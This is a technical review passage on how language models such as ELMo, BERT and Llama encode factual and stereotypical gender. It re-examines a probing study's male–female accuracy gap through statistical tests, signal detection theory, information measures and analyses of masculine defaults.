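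The probe was trained on 62 nouns and tested on 21 others. Its predictions of factual gender correlated with the true values at 0.93 to 0.95 in all three models. For stereotypical gender, the correlation was 0.88 in BERT-base, 0.95 in BERT-large and 0.45 in ELECTRA. Stereotypical gender took up 18 to 80 coordinates out of 256 to 1,024, and some of these also carried factual gender.

Limisiewicz and Mareček next removed the stereotype coordinates from the top layers. In a gentler variant, they kept any coordinate that had a larger weight for factual gender. They tested the models on passages from a set called GAP, in which a hidden pronoun refers to a person whom the text usually names. The table shows how often each model predicted the right pronoun when they altered only the top layer:

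| Model | Coordinates removed | "He" and similar | "She" and similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | None | 75.2% | 71.2% |
| | Stereotype | 73.3% | 53.1% |
| | Stereotype, gentler variant | 73.4% | 58.4% |
| BERT-large | None | 81.6% | 78.1% |
| | Stereotype | 75.7% | 62.4% |
| | Stereotype, gentler variant | 78.2% | 72.6% |
| ELECTRA | None | 68.0% | 62.4% |
| | Stereotype | 73.1% | 28.0% |
| | Stereotype, gentler variant | 75.7% | 64.2% |

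Removing the coordinates thought to encode stereotypes made all three models much worse at predicting female pronouns, even though names and other words in the passage often indicate the gender. Those coordinates must therefore have encoded more than stereotypes. The gentler variant restored some of the lost accuracy, and in ELECTRA it improved on the original model, perhaps because stereotyped words no longer interfered.

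The separation was also incomplete for individual nouns. In BERT-base, the gentler variant reduced the mean squared RGP by 63% for neutral nouns such as "nurse", but also by 39% for gendered ones such as "queen", where a preference for one pronoun is correct. Limisiewicz and Mareček acknowledge that their method leaves some bias and that their probe detects only linear patterns. They also located the stereotype in the vector of a hidden pronoun and factual gender in the vector of a hidden noun, so the two signals might overlap to a different degree in the vector of a visible "nurse".

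### Entanglement in larger models

Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025), in *Dual Debiasing*, extended this work to Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. They prove that one can erase the stereotype without affecting factual gender if, given the vector, the two are statistically independent, and if the vector is correlated with them along directions at right angles to each other. But they consider the independence unlikely in practice, and their results fit that expectation. To measure each influence, they modelled the difference between the probabilities of "he" and "she" as

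$$y = a_s x_s + a_f x_f + b_0,$$

where $x_s$ and $x_f$ are human ratings of a word's stereotypical and factual gender. Their method for preserving factual gender reduced $a_s$ by 45–51% in the three models, but it also reduced $a_f$ by 36–40%.

In *GKnow* (2026), Veloso and Schütze looked for the source of this entanglement in two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-7B. They wrote prompts that require a model to infer gender from a pronoun, a name, a gendered noun or a stereotype. For example, "The sister is nice, isn't…" tests factual gender, and "The nurse is nice, isn't…" tests a stereotype. For each type of prompt, they identified a circuit, the smallest set of connections that reproduces at least 80% of the model's behaviour. The circuits overlapped heavily, and in Llama the circuit for stating a person's gender from a stereotype was fully sufficient for stating it from a pronoun.

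Veloso and Schütze also switched off the 50 neurons that contributed most to stereotyped answers in Llama. The average probability of the stereotyped answer fell from 67.7% to 47.0%, but the probability of the correct answer to factual prompts also fell, from 91.5% to 79.9%. The model had preferred the correct answer for every factual prompt, but after the change it failed on about one in ten. They warn that this change would look like an improvement on a benchmark containing only stereotypes.

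These results don't directly contradict the partial separation in BERT. A circuit covers the whole route from input to answer, and both kinds of prompt end in the same choice, such as between "she" and "he", so the circuits would share their last steps even if the two signals were separate in the model's vector for "nurse". Veloso and Schütze's comparison supports this to some extent, because circuits transferred better between prompts that called for the same type of answer. Factual gender in their benchmark also comes from the subject, as in "the sister", rather than from a pronoun that refers to an occupation word. *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026) is closer to that case because it examines whether stereotypes dominate the gender information in a Dutch BERT's vectors for professions.

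If the two signals do overlap in an occupation word's vector, the stereotype can interfere with a probe even on swapped sentences. Suppose "nurse" adds 1 to some coordinate and "engineer" subtracts 1. A nearby "she" adds 2 and a nearby "he" subtracts 2, but distant pronouns add or subtract only 0.5. A probe that answers "female" whenever the coordinate is positive labels every sentence with a nearby pronoun correctly. With distant pronouns, it is still right about female nurses (1.5) and male engineers (−1.5), but it labels male nurses as female (0.5) and female engineers as male (−0.5). If both distances are equally common, its accuracy is 75%, and all its mistakes are on people who don't fit the stereotype. A probe that could also identify the occupation from other coordinates could correct for this by using different thresholds for nurses and engineers, if it had seen enough of both in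 training.

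## Whether unequal accuracy shows unequal propagation

Stereotypes can cause mistakes about both genders, but Zhao and colleagues' probe made 12 mistakes on female contexts and only three on male ones. This supports their second inference, that ELMo transfers information about men better than information about women, if all of the following are true:

1. The difference between the scores is not due to chance.
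2. The male and female contexts do not differ in any other way that affects the probe.
3. The probe itself does not favour the answer "male".
4. Per-class accuracy measures how much information about that gender reached the vector.

Zhao and colleagues do not argue for any of these, and the calculations below are not from their paper. The calculations start from the reconstructed counts of 59 and 50 correct answers out of 62.

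### A gap of nine contexts

The probe made 3 mistakes on contexts of one gender and 12 on the other. If it were equally accurate on both, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2.5% of the time (Fisher's exact test). With so few contexts, the size of the accuracy gap is very uncertain, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 26 percentage points.

Fisher's test treats the 124 contexts as unrelated, but they form 62 pairs, each with a male and a female version. A paired test (McNemar's) uses only the pairs in which the probe got one version right and the other wrong. The result depends on how many pairs the probe got wrong in both versions, which Zhao and colleagues do not report. If all 15 mistakes fall in different pairs, the probe got only the female version wrong in 12 of the 15 pairs, and p = 0.035. If the three male mistakes fall in pairs where the female version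 is also wrong, the test uses the nine remaining pairs with a mistake, all in the female version, and p = 0.004.

These values are all below the conventional limit of 0.05, but they overstate the evidence because the same occupation probably appears several times among the 62 sentences. If "president" accounted for ten of them and its vectors leaned strongly male, the probe might mislabel all ten female versions. Both tests would count these as ten independent mistakes, although all ten would result from the same male lean. If such repetition halved the effective number of contexts, a gap of the same size would have a p-value of about 0.08.

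The tests also assume a single, fixed probe. If Zhao and colleagues tuned ν on these same sentences, they chose among up to ten gaps. Even without tuning, the p-values only concern how this trained probe would do on more sentences. A different set of 539 training sentences would produce a different probe and possibly a different gap.

### Female contexts as edited copies

Gender swapping can leave one gender with mostly original sentences and the other with mostly edited copies. If the original text had eight men for every woman, about 55 of the 62 male contexts would be original sentences, while about 55 of the female contexts would be edited copies. A probe that was 97% accurate on originals and 79% accurate on copies, regardless of gender, would then get 59 male and 50 female contexts right, exactly matching the reconstructed result.

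In 2018, Zhao and colleagues replaced names with codes such as "E1". If they did not do so here, names could make the edited copies harder to classify. *It's All in the Name* (Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues, 2019) discusses a text in which "Tom" is later called "he" and described as a powerful executive. If one changes "he" to "she" but leaves "Tom", the vector for "executive" may reflect both the man's name and the female pronoun. If 18 of the 55 edited female contexts kept a man's name, and the probe misclassified half of those as a result, that would account for all nine extra mistakes. The reverse problem, a woman's name in a male context, could arise in only about seven contexts.

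Hall Maudslay and colleagues swapped the names too. Using US records of first names, they paired 2,500 male names with 2,500 female names that were similarly common and similarly specific to one gender. Matching by specificity alone could turn "James" into the much rarer "Sybil". In a probing experiment, a rare name might be a weaker cue for ELMo, so poor matching could itself produce an accuracy gap. Codes such as "E1" avoid this because they are the same in both versions. *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation* (2023) objects that real text contains names, so a result for text with codes might not hold for ordinary news.

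The swapping can also go wrong. *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (2018) describes the basic method, which is to look up each gendered word in a list of pairs such as "he" and "she" or "actor" and "actress". *FairFlow* (2024) gives examples of the errors this causes in biographies. A woman's "Bachelor and Masters of Accountancy" became "his Spinster and Mistresses of Accountancy". In another case, "Laura" became "Anthony" and "her" became "his", but "herself" stayed because it was not on the list. A leftover "himself" in a female context would have the same effect as a leftover "Tom". Zhao and colleagues' 2018 rules are probably better, because crowd workers marked and rewrote the gendered phrases in part of the corpus. A gendered word that occurs only in the rest of the corpus could still be missing from the rules.

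A gender-swapped sentence may be grammatical but still contradict what ELMo learned from the news. The surname "Obama", for example, usually occurs with "he" in news text, so a swapped sentence that combines it with "she" contains conflicting cues. *Counter-GAP* (2023), a test set for coreference, counts a swapped sentence as invalid if it gives a historical person the opposite gender.

Some evidence suggests that swapping does little harm once codes replace the names. In 2018, Zhao and colleagues ran two coreference systems on original and gender-swapped text. The neural system's score fell from 66.4 to 65.9, and an older system's from 61.3 to 60.3. These scores cover all coreference, including links that have nothing to do with gender, so they could hide a larger effect on occupation words.

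Hall Maudslay and colleagues also propose swapping a random half of the texts instead of adding a copy of each one. This avoids duplicated text, but most female contexts would still be edited. A better control would apply edits that leave the gender unchanged. *Counter-GAP* does this for coreference by exchanging names of the same gender within a passage. If a probe became less accurate on male contexts after such edits, editing would explain part of the gap.

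### The position of the threshold

Signal detection theory describes decisions based on a score, such as the probe's, with two quantities. Sensitivity is how far apart the scores of the two groups are, and the criterion is where the threshold lies between them. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to decisions by language models about when to act, gives the standard formulas:

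$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right].$$

$H$ is the share of female contexts that the probe labels "female" (50/62), and $F$ is the share of male contexts that it labels "female" (3/62). The function $z$ converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the centre. Since $z(H) = 0.87$ and $z(F) = -1.66$, $d' = 2.5$ and $c = 0.4$.

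The published accuracies therefore fit two equally wide bell curves whose centres are 2.5 standard deviations apart, with a threshold 0.4 standard deviations from the midpoint, towards the female centre. Moving the threshold to the midpoint would make the probe about 90% accurate on both genders without any change to ELMo or its vectors.

Psychologists make the same correction for people. In *Detection and Discrimination of Auditory Alerts in Single- and Dual-Task Conditions*, participants had to tell "friendly" alerts from "enemy" ones. The paper treats the share of correct answers as biased, so it also calculates the share each participant would have achieved with a neutral criterion.

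Levi, Danino and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reject common measures like d′ and Corrected Recognition, embrace da* that, without a correction, patients might seem to have a worse memory than healthy people when they are only less inclined to say that they recognise something. They ran 1,962 sets of simulated experiments comparing two conditions with equal sensitivity but different criteria. When a measure's assumptions did not match the simulated data, it often showed a false difference in sensitivity, and did so more often with more data, up to 100% of the time. Similarly, testing Zhao and colleagues' probe on 6,000 contexts would make the gap more certain, but it would not show whether the threshold caused it.

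A neglected offset may also affect *Is She Even Relevant?*, the study of a Dutch BERT's vectors for professions. Its linear classifier computes $w \cdot x + b$ and labels a vector male if the result is positive. To label professions in test sentences, however, the study uses the sign of $w \cdot x$ alone, without the offset $b$. If $b$ were −0.8, a vector with $w \cdot x = 0.5$ would be female according to the trained classifier but male according to the sign of $w \cdot x$. Unless $b$ is close to zero, some of the study's "male" labels could result from omitting it.

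### Unequal spreads

The calculation for ELMo assumed that male and female scores are equally spread out. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) uses a version of the theory that drops this assumption. Suppose the two centres are at −1 and +1 and the threshold is at 0, halfway between them. To match the published accuracies, the standard deviations must be 0.60 for men and 1.16 for women, so the female scores are about 1.9 times as spread out.

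This explanation is closer to what Zhao and colleagues concluded, because it means that ELMo marks women less consistently than it marks men. Under this explanation, a gap would also remain at the threshold with the fewest mistakes, about −0.1, where the probe would be right for 93% of men and 83% of women.

Two accuracies cannot distinguish between a shifted threshold and unequal spreads, because each explanation has enough free parameters to fit them perfectly. Nor does it help to report $d'$ instead of accuracy. *ROC curve analyses of eyewitness identification decisions* warns that $d'$ itself depends on the criterion whenever the spreads differ. Levi and colleagues recommend a measure that allows for this,

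$$d_a = \sqrt{\frac{2}{1+s^2}}\,\left[z(H) - s\, z(F)\right],$$

where $s$ is the male standard deviation divided by the female one. For equal spreads, $d_a$ is the same as $d'$, which is 2.5 here. For $s = 0.52$, it is 2.2. One has to know the spreads to choose between these values, and Zhao and colleagues do not report them.

### Contexts that leave no trace

An accuracy gap can also arise when some vectors contain no usable information about gender. Suppose that the occupation word's vector contains no such information in a fifth of the contexts of each gender, perhaps because the pronoun is too far away, and indicates gender clearly in the rest. Propagation is then equal for men and women. But the probe must classify every vector as male or female, and if it labels all the uninformative ones male, it will be right for 100% of male contexts and 80% of female contexts.

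A slightly different version reproduces the counts exactly. Suppose nine contexts of each gender leave no trace in the embedding, and the probe gets 50 of the other 53 right for each gender. If the probe answers "male" whenever there is no trace, it gets nine more male contexts right and no more female ones, for totals of 59 and 50. Levi and colleagues describe a similar model of memory, in which people who can neither recognise an item nor rule it out have to guess.

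This explanation requires the probe to favor "male" for blank vectors, and it is unclear why it would. The ratio of men to women in the training data would not explain the preference, because Zhao and colleagues trained on equal numbers. About half of the blank training vectors would be female, so either answer would produce about the same number of training mistakes. The offset could cause the preference, and so could a chance cluster of male examples near the blank vectors.

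Another possible cause is that ELMo represents people as male by default, a tendency researchers have found in other recurrent language models. A vector that received no gender information from its context would then resemble the vectors of male contexts.

If ELMo's default vector already represents a man, the probe could even be more accurate for the gender whose information propagates less. Suppose "he" never changes the vector, while "she" changes it in 80% of female contexts. Out of 100 male and 100 female contexts, 120 then have the default vector, 100 of them male and 20 female. "Male" is the best answer for these 120, so even an ideal probe trained on balanced data would be right in 100% of male contexts and 80% of female contexts. Yet only the female pronoun has affected the vector, so female information propagates better in this example.

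### Information about one of two genders

If the label is binary, knowing that an engineer is not male is the same as knowing that the engineer is female, so a vector can't contain information about men that isn't also information about women. Per-class accuracy seems to separate the two only because it groups mistakes by the true gender.

Grouping the results by the probe's answer reverses the ranking. The probe answered "female" 53 times and was right 50 times, a precision of 94%. It answered "male" 71 times and was right 59 times, a precision of 83%. Someone who had only the probe's answers could therefore trust "female" more than "male", which might suggest that ELMo represents women more clearly.

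Precision also depends on the ratio of male to female contexts. In text with eight men for every woman, the same probe's "female" answers would be right only 68% of the time, and its "male" answers 98% of the time. Per-class accuracy does not change with this ratio, so it describes the probe better, but it still does not measure information about one gender.

*Is She Even Relevant?* shows how per-class accuracy can mislead. The researchers trained a separate classifier on each of the 768 coordinates of their Dutch BERT's vectors to distinguish male words such as "father" from female words such as "mother". Accuracy on male words was high for many coordinates. Accuracy on female words varied more, reaching at most 74% and falling below 10% for several coordinates. They concluded that the model spreads male information over many coordinates and concentrates female information in a few.

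A coordinate with, for example, 95% accuracy on male words and 8% on female words is nearly useless for identifying either gender. The two accuracies add up to 103%, and those of a classifier that ignored its input would add up to 100% on average. A classifier with only a weak signal may give almost every word the same label, so the higher accuracy on male words could simply mean that this label was usually "male".

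It is nevertheless possible to divide mutual information between the genders. Neuroscientists have a similar problem when they want to know how well a neuron's responses encode one particular stimulus. Bezzi (2018), in *Quantifying the information transmitted in a single stimulus*, compares four definitions. One measures how far the distribution of responses to a stimulus diverges from the overall distribution. For a vector $r$ and a gender $z$, it is

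$$I(z) = \sum_r p(r \mid z) \log_2 \frac{p(r \mid z)}{p(r)}.$$

The average of $I(z)$ over both genders is the mutual information. Bezzi notes that this is the only way to divide mutual information that never gives a negative value. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, write $I(z)$ as the average reduction in surprise at the true outcome.

The probe's answers can be used in place of the vectors to calculate information about gender. For a male context, the answer "male" raises the probability that the context is male from 50% to 83%, a gain of 0.73 bits. The answer "female" lowers it from 50% to 6%, a loss of 3.14 bits. The probe answers "male" for 59 of the 62 male contexts and "female" for the other three, so the average gain is 0.55 bits. The same calculation gives 0.44 bits for female contexts.

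This is the most defensible sense in which the experiment favours men, but it concerns only the probe's answers. An answer discards most of what is in the vector, so even without sampling error, 0.55 and 0.44 bits would only be lower bounds on the information in the vectors. If every vector determines the gender, the vectors carry exactly one bit for each gender, which is the maximum, and there is no inequality. Pimentel and colleagues' argument about unique vectors implies that this is the case when the sentence settles the gender. The difference between 0.55 and 0.44 bits also depends on the probe's threshold. With equal bell curves and a neutral threshold, both values would be about 0.52 bits.

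The other three definitions lead to different conclusions from the same counts:

| Definition of information about a gender | Male, bits | Female, bits |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence from the overall distribution | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| How much more predictable the answer is when one knows the gender | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| How much less uncertain the gender is after a typical answer | 0.36 | 0.62 |
| How well the answers separate this gender from all others | 0.49 | 0.49 |

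The third definition, stimulus-specific information, favours women. Butts and Goldman (2006), in *Tuning Curves, Neuronal Variability, and Sensory Coding*, use it because they consider a stimulus well encoded if it produces unambiguous responses. Most female contexts produce the probe's "female" answer, which is less ambiguous than its "male" answer. A drawback is that a man whom the probe labels "female" also counts as well encoded, because the answer reduces uncertainty even though it is wrong.

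The fourth definition gives the same value for both genders, because separating men from everyone else is the same task as separating women from everyone else. Butts and Goldman make a related point about experiments with two stimuli. For these, they report only the average, which measures how well the neuron encodes the pair.

### Telling the explanations apart

Zhao and colleagues could have tested several of these explanations with the scores that their probe had already computed. The simplest step would be to plot the scores of the 62 male and 62 female contexts. Each explanation predicts a different pattern:

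| Explanation | Distribution of scores | Male and female accuracy at the threshold with fewest mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted threshold | Two equally wide groups | 90% and 90% |
| Unequal spreads | Female group 1.9 times as wide | 93% and 83% |
| Blank vectors | A third group, half male and half female | Anything from 95% and 81% to 81% and 95% |

The last row has a range because the total number of mistakes is the same whether the nine blanks of each gender are labelled "male" or "female". Even 62 contexts per gender might be enough to choose between the first two rows. If the scores are independent and bell-shaped, two groups of that size with the same true width would rarely differ in measured width by a factor of more than about 1.3.

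An ROC curve plots the share of female contexts labelled "female" against the share of male contexts labelled "female" at every possible threshold. If the scores follow two bell curves, applying $z$ to both shares turns the curve into a straight line whose slope is the ratio of the male spread to the female spread. The slope would be 1 for a shifted threshold and 0.52 for the unequal spreads calculated above. With a group of blank vectors, the result would generally be curved.

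The area under the ROC curve is the probability that a randomly chosen female context scores higher than a randomly chosen male one. It would be 0.96 for the shifted threshold and 0.94 for unequal spreads, so the area alone could hardly distinguish the two. Levi and colleagues found that the area can depend on the criterion when researchers calculate it from only a few thresholds. This matters less for a probe, because 124 different scores provide up to 124 thresholds.

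*Represented but misread* (2026) uses these tools to study how language models judge whether a text is AI-generated. It reports sensitivity, calculated from the area under the curve, separately from the criterion. The researchers also tried to shift the criterion by telling the models that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts were AI-generated, which should leave sensitivity unchanged. One could adapt this test by training the gender probe on data with 20%, 50% and 80% female contexts. If the accuracy gap reversed while the ROC curve stayed much the same, the gap would mainly reflect the threshold.

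One could also test the probe by comparing the scores of each sentence and its gender-swapped version, and labelling the higher-scoring one female. The offset is the same in both scores, so it cancels. On the reconstructed counts, the female version scores higher in at least 47 of the 62 pairs and possibly in all of them. If the true number were close to 62, ELMo's vectors would distinguish "she" from "he" in almost every sentence, and most of the 15 mistakes would come from using one threshold for all sentences.

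Such a forced choice produces one accuracy for the pair, so it cannot show whether "he" or "she" has the larger effect. That would require a third version without a gender cue, such as "the engineer went back home". One could then measure how far "she" raises the probe's score above that of the neutral version and how far "he" lowers it. This measures unequal propagation more directly than comparing two accuracies does, although equal differences in an RBF probe's score need not correspond to equal changes in the vector.

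Repeating the training-test split would show how much the accuracy gap depends on which sentences are in each set. A researcher could split the 601 original sentences 100 times, keeping swapped pairs together and tuning ν only on the training set, and record both accuracies each time. Splitting by word, as in *Is She Even Relevant?*, would show whether the gap also appears for occupations that are not in the training set. If the gap often changed direction, it would be wrong to attribute it to ELMo. If it persisted, edited sentences could still be the cause, because every split would contain them. About 67 of the 601 originals would be about women if the ratio of eight to one is right. Over many splits, the researcher could test the probe on all of these unaltered sentences and compare its accuracy with that on unaltered sentences about men.

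## Masculine as the default in recurrent language models

If the accuracy gap persisted across many splits and on unedited sentences, the explanation would have to involve ELMo itself. One possible explanation is a masculine default, meaning that the model treats a person as male unless there is enough evidence that the person is female. Two studies of recurrent language models similar to ELMo found signs of such a default. But a default should make female cues affect the model more than male ones, which fits poorly with the idea that female information propagates less.

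Linguists call this kind of asymmetry markedness. The unmarked word in a pair is the general one, such as "lion", which can refer to an animal of either sex, while the marked word, "lioness", refers only to a female. *Marked Attribute Bias in Natural Language Inference* (2021) applies the idea to models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. The sentence "A person prepared a meal" does not indicate whether the person is a man or a woman. The models still leaned towards accepting the claim that the person was a man, but treated the claim that the person was a woman as undecided.

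### Splitting a prediction into contributions

Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, looked for the source of such a default inside an LSTM, the type of recurrent network that ELMo also uses. Their model processes text from left to right, has two layers of 650 units each, and learned from Wikipedia articles. An LSTM keeps a memory $c_t$, which it updates at each word $t$ and uses to compute its state $h_t$:

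$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t).$$

Here $\tilde{c}_t$ is new content, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. The gates $f_t$, $i_t$ and $o_t$ contain numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much the network keeps, adds and outputs. The gates and the new content depend on the current word, the previous state and a set of intercepts, which are constants that stay the same for every sentence. The scores for all possible next words are

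$$z_t = D h_t + b_d,$$

where $b_d$ contains a further intercept for each word in the vocabulary. A higher score means a higher probability.

Contextual decomposition splits the state into a part $\beta_t$ that comes from a chosen phrase and a part $\gamma_t$ that comes from everything else, so that

$$z_t = D\beta_t + D\gamma_t + b_d.$$

For a sentence that begins "The father likes the woman, because", this gives the contribution of "the father" to the score of "he".

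The split is complicated because functions like tanh don't simply add up their inputs. Jumelet and colleagues add the inputs in every possible order and average the change each one causes. If the inputs are 2 and −1, the output is tanh(1) = 0.76. Adding the 2 first raises the output by 0.96, and adding it second raises it by 1.52, so it contributes 1.24 on average. The −1 contributes −0.48, and the two contributions add up to 0.76.

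When a gate that depends on one word lets through information from another, the researchers choose to credit the word that supplied the information. They can also treat the intercepts as the chosen phrase to see what the model would predict from its constants.

The exact contributions depend on these choices, so the direction of an effect is more reliable than its size. In an earlier version, Jumelet and colleagues always added the intercepts first. When they left out all interactions with the intercepts inside the network, the model chose the correct verb form in sentences such as "the boy greets the guy" in 7.7% of cases under the old rule and 69.7% under the new one. The overall pattern of results stayed the same. In *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) later tested several methods for measuring interactions between inputs on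 models that had fully mastered an artificial grammar. Some methods recovered the grammar's rules, but only in specific configurations.

### "He" after two women

For gender, Jumelet and colleagues used sentence templates from WinoBias that mention two people and stop just before a pronoun. One set of sentences used words with a definite gender, such as "king" and "bride". The other used stereotypically male or female occupations. Each set had four conditions, depending on the gender of the subject and the object, with 500 sentences per condition. The table shows how often "he" scored higher than "she":

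| Subject, object | Gendered words, full model | Gendered words, network intercepts only | Occupations, full model | Occupations, network intercepts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male, male | 100% | 93.2% | 100% | 88.0% |
| Male, female | 58.6% | 96.0% | 94.6% | 84.8% |
| Female, male | 37.0% | 98.0% | 88.8% | 91.0% |
| Female, female | 1.2% | 92.2% | 84.6% | 89.2% |

The model used definite gender, since it favoured "she" in 98.8% of the sentences about two women. But with two stereotypically female occupations, it favoured "he" 84.6% of the time. A nurse or a housekeeper can be a man, so this is not an error, but it is asymmetric because the model never favoured "she" with two stereotypically male occupations.

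The "network intercepts only" columns leave out the output intercepts $b_d$, which are 7.75 for "he" and 6.09 for "she". The difference of 1.66 multiplies the odds of "he" over "she" by about 5.3. With the output intercepts included, the constants alone favoured "he" in every sentence of all eight conditions. The masculine default is therefore partly in the output layer and partly in the recurrent network.

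Female nouns have to outweigh this advantage. Without the output intercepts, the contribution of a single noun such as "bride" favoured "she" in about 99% of sentences. With the intercepts included, it favoured "he" in 29% to 89% of sentences, depending on the condition. When both people were women, neither noun alone was usually enough to outweigh the intercepts, but the full model nearly always favoured "she".

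Male nouns also seem to contribute. Even without the output intercepts, their contributions favoured "he" in 86% to 98% of sentences. But these contributions include the noun's interactions with the intercepts inside the network, which also favour "he". Jumelet and colleagues removed those interactions for singular and plural verbs but not for gender, so it is unclear how much of the preference comes from words like "father".

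### Why female cues should have a larger effect

In sentences about one man and one woman, the female noun pushed the prediction towards "she" much more strongly than the male noun pushed it towards "he". A small part of this difference arises because Jumelet and colleagues divided each contribution by the pronoun's total score, which includes the output intercept. The intercept is larger for "he", so if the other parts of the score are equal, the same contribution is a smaller share of the total.

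The rest is what one would expect from a model with a masculine default. Suppose that, without any cue, a model gives a person an 80% probability of being male, and that a clear cue should make it 99% sure of the person's gender. A male cue then has to raise the log-odds of male from 1.39 to 4.60, a change of 3.21. A female cue has to lower them from 1.39 to −4.60, a change of 5.98, which is almost twice as large.

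If the same holds for occupation words in ELMo, "she" should change the vector for "engineer" more than "he" does. Zhao and colleagues concluded instead that ELMo represents male information more accurately. But the accuracy gap they found could also occur if "she" has the larger effect, whether only "she" changes the vector, as in the earlier example, or both pronouns do. Suppose a coordinate is 0 without any cue, "he" moves it to −1, and "she" moves it to +3. A probe with its threshold halfway between those two values has it at +1. If a pronoun is so far away that only a quarter of its effect reaches the occupation word, the values are −0.25 for "he" and +0.75 for "she". Both are on the male side of the threshold, so the probe classifies the male context correctly and the female context incorrectly, even though "she" has three times the effect of "he".

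A default does not cause a gap in every case. If it only added the same vector $v$ to every occupation vector, an RBF probe trained on those vectors would give exactly the same answers as before, because all distances stay the same:

$$\|(x + v) - (x' + v)\| = \|x - x'\|.$$

The masculine default matters if an occupation word with a weak or missing gender cue ends up closer to the male contexts than to the female ones, as in the threshold example.

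Manna, Alishahi and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Paying Attention to Her?*, found a related asymmetry in three transformers that translate English into Italian. In two of them, attention from an occupation word to a female pronoun was concentrated in a few places in the network, while attention to male pronouns was weaker and more spread out. But they analysed only sentence pairs that the model had translated correctly with both pronouns, and 62% to 82% of these involved stereotypically female occupations. Most of the female pronouns therefore matched the stereotype and most of the male ones contradicted it, which could explain the difference in attention without any masculine default.

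### Does the default come from word frequency?

The simplest explanation for a masculine default is that the training text mentions more men. "He" was nearly four times as frequent as "she" in the training text for Jumelet and colleagues' model. If the two pronouns' output intercepts reflected only this ratio, they would differ by about log 4, or 1.39, which is close to the actual difference of 1.66. ELMo's corpus had a similar imbalance, with 3.3 male pronouns for every female one.

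The same model's results on singular and plural verbs seem to contradict an explanation based on frequency. Jumelet and colleagues tested sentences such as "The boys near the car greet", where the verb must agree with "boys", not "car". Using only the intercepts, the model chose the correct verb for at least 97% of singular subjects but at most 33% of plural ones. Singular was the default even though the plural verb forms were over five times as frequent in the training text. The output intercepts did follow frequency and were higher on average for plural verbs, but the singular default came from the recurrent network. Jumelet and colleagues conclude that a default does not depend directly on frequency.

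The counterexample is weaker than it looks because, as Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) point out in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, the English plural verb form is also the infinitive and is used with "I" and "you". "Greet" is therefore common partly because of phrases like "to greet". The verb counts don't show that plural subjects are more frequent than singular ones, and a network choosing a verb after "the boy" or "the boys" could have learned its default from how often each kind of subject occurs.

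Lakretz and colleagues' own results for the same model also don't fit a simple singular default. They found that when the verb is far away, the model needs one unit for singular subjects and another for plural ones. With a pure singular default, it would need only the plural unit. When a noun of the opposite number stood between subject and verb, the model was correct for 92.0% of plural subjects and 87.2% of singular ones, although a singular default should favour the singular. Lakretz and colleagues suggest that the model falls back on the plural form, which is more frequent. The results on number are therefore a poor basis for ruling out frequency as the cause of the masculine default.

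Changing the training text tests this more directly. *Pythia* (2023) repeated the last 7% of training for language models of different sizes, with all masculine pronouns replaced by feminine ones. This reduced stereotyping on two tests, and on one of them the largest retrained model favoured answers that contradicted the stereotypes. *Rewriting History* (2025) reports that swapping the pronouns in documents about stereotyped occupations also reduced bias in a newer family of models. Pronoun frequencies thus affect which gender a model associates with an occupation. Neither experiment measured which gender a model defaults to when the text gives no cue, so the effect of pronoun frequency on that default remains untested.

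### One unit for female words

van der Wal, Jumelet and colleagues (2022), in *The Birth of Bias*, studied how gender develops during training. They trained an LSTM of nearly the same design three times, each time from different random weights, and saved copies along the way. From each copy they took the input vectors, which are the same for a word in every sentence. They then trained linear classifiers to separate the words in 82 pairs such as "son" and "daughter", using 80% of the data for training and 20% for testing.

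A classifier that used all 650 units of the input vectors reached about 85% accuracy after one pass through the text and settled at about 93% after three. A classifier that used only the most informative unit started at chance and reached about 90% after roughly four passes. The difference between 93% and 90% amounts to about one word, since the test set contained only about 33. One unit therefore carried nearly all the gender information that a linear classifier could find.

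This unit mainly separated female words from all other words, while the remaining units mainly separated male words. The unit fits the idea of female as the marked gender. If it is high for "queen" and low for both "king" and "table", it distinguishes female words but does not separate male words from neutral ones. It can still identify both genders on a test that contains only male and female words. But male cannot simply be the absence of a female signal in this model, because the other units also contained information about male words. *The Birth of Bias* suggests that the two genders differ in how concentrated their information is. *Is She Even Relevant?* extended its method to a Dutch BERT.

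Among the occupation words that van der Wal and colleagues plotted, however, the input vectors leaned more strongly towards female than towards male. To study states that depend on context, the researchers used 276 sentence templates, such as "A janitor is playing the guitar", and measured whether the network's final state was more similar to the one for the same sentence with "man" or with "woman". The occupations' leanings in the two measurements had a correlation of about 0.6, but the stronger lean towards female was much less apparent in the sentence comparison.

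Van der Wal and colleagues used the method of Ravfogel and colleagues to remove the main gender direction from the input vectors, and the effect differed between the two measurements. In the input vectors, four stereotypically female occupations lost much of their female lean, while the male lean of four stereotypically male occupations increased. In the similarity task, the male lean fell more than the female lean. The researchers have no satisfying explanation for this difference, but it means that one cannot infer from an asymmetry in a network's input vectors how the network treats men and women in context.

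### From predicted pronouns to occupation vectors

The best evidence that ELMo has a masculine default comes from a related model. Jumelet and colleagues repeated their experiments on a model from *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling* (Jozefowicz, Vinyals and colleagues, 2016) and reported similar results but gave no figures. Peters and colleagues based ELMo on the best single model in that paper, halving its dimensions and training it on the same One Billion Word Benchmark. ELMo's left-to-right network therefore probably has a similar default when it predicts pronouns.

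However, in "the engineer went back to her home", only ELMo's right-to-left network can pass information from "her" to "engineer", and neither Jumelet and colleagues nor van der Wal and colleagues studied a right-to-left network. Their experiments also differ from that of Zhao and colleagues, who gave ELMo the pronoun and examined the noun. Jumelet and colleagues gave their model the nouns and examined which pronoun it predicted, while van der Wal and colleagues examined input vectors and the similarity of sentences.

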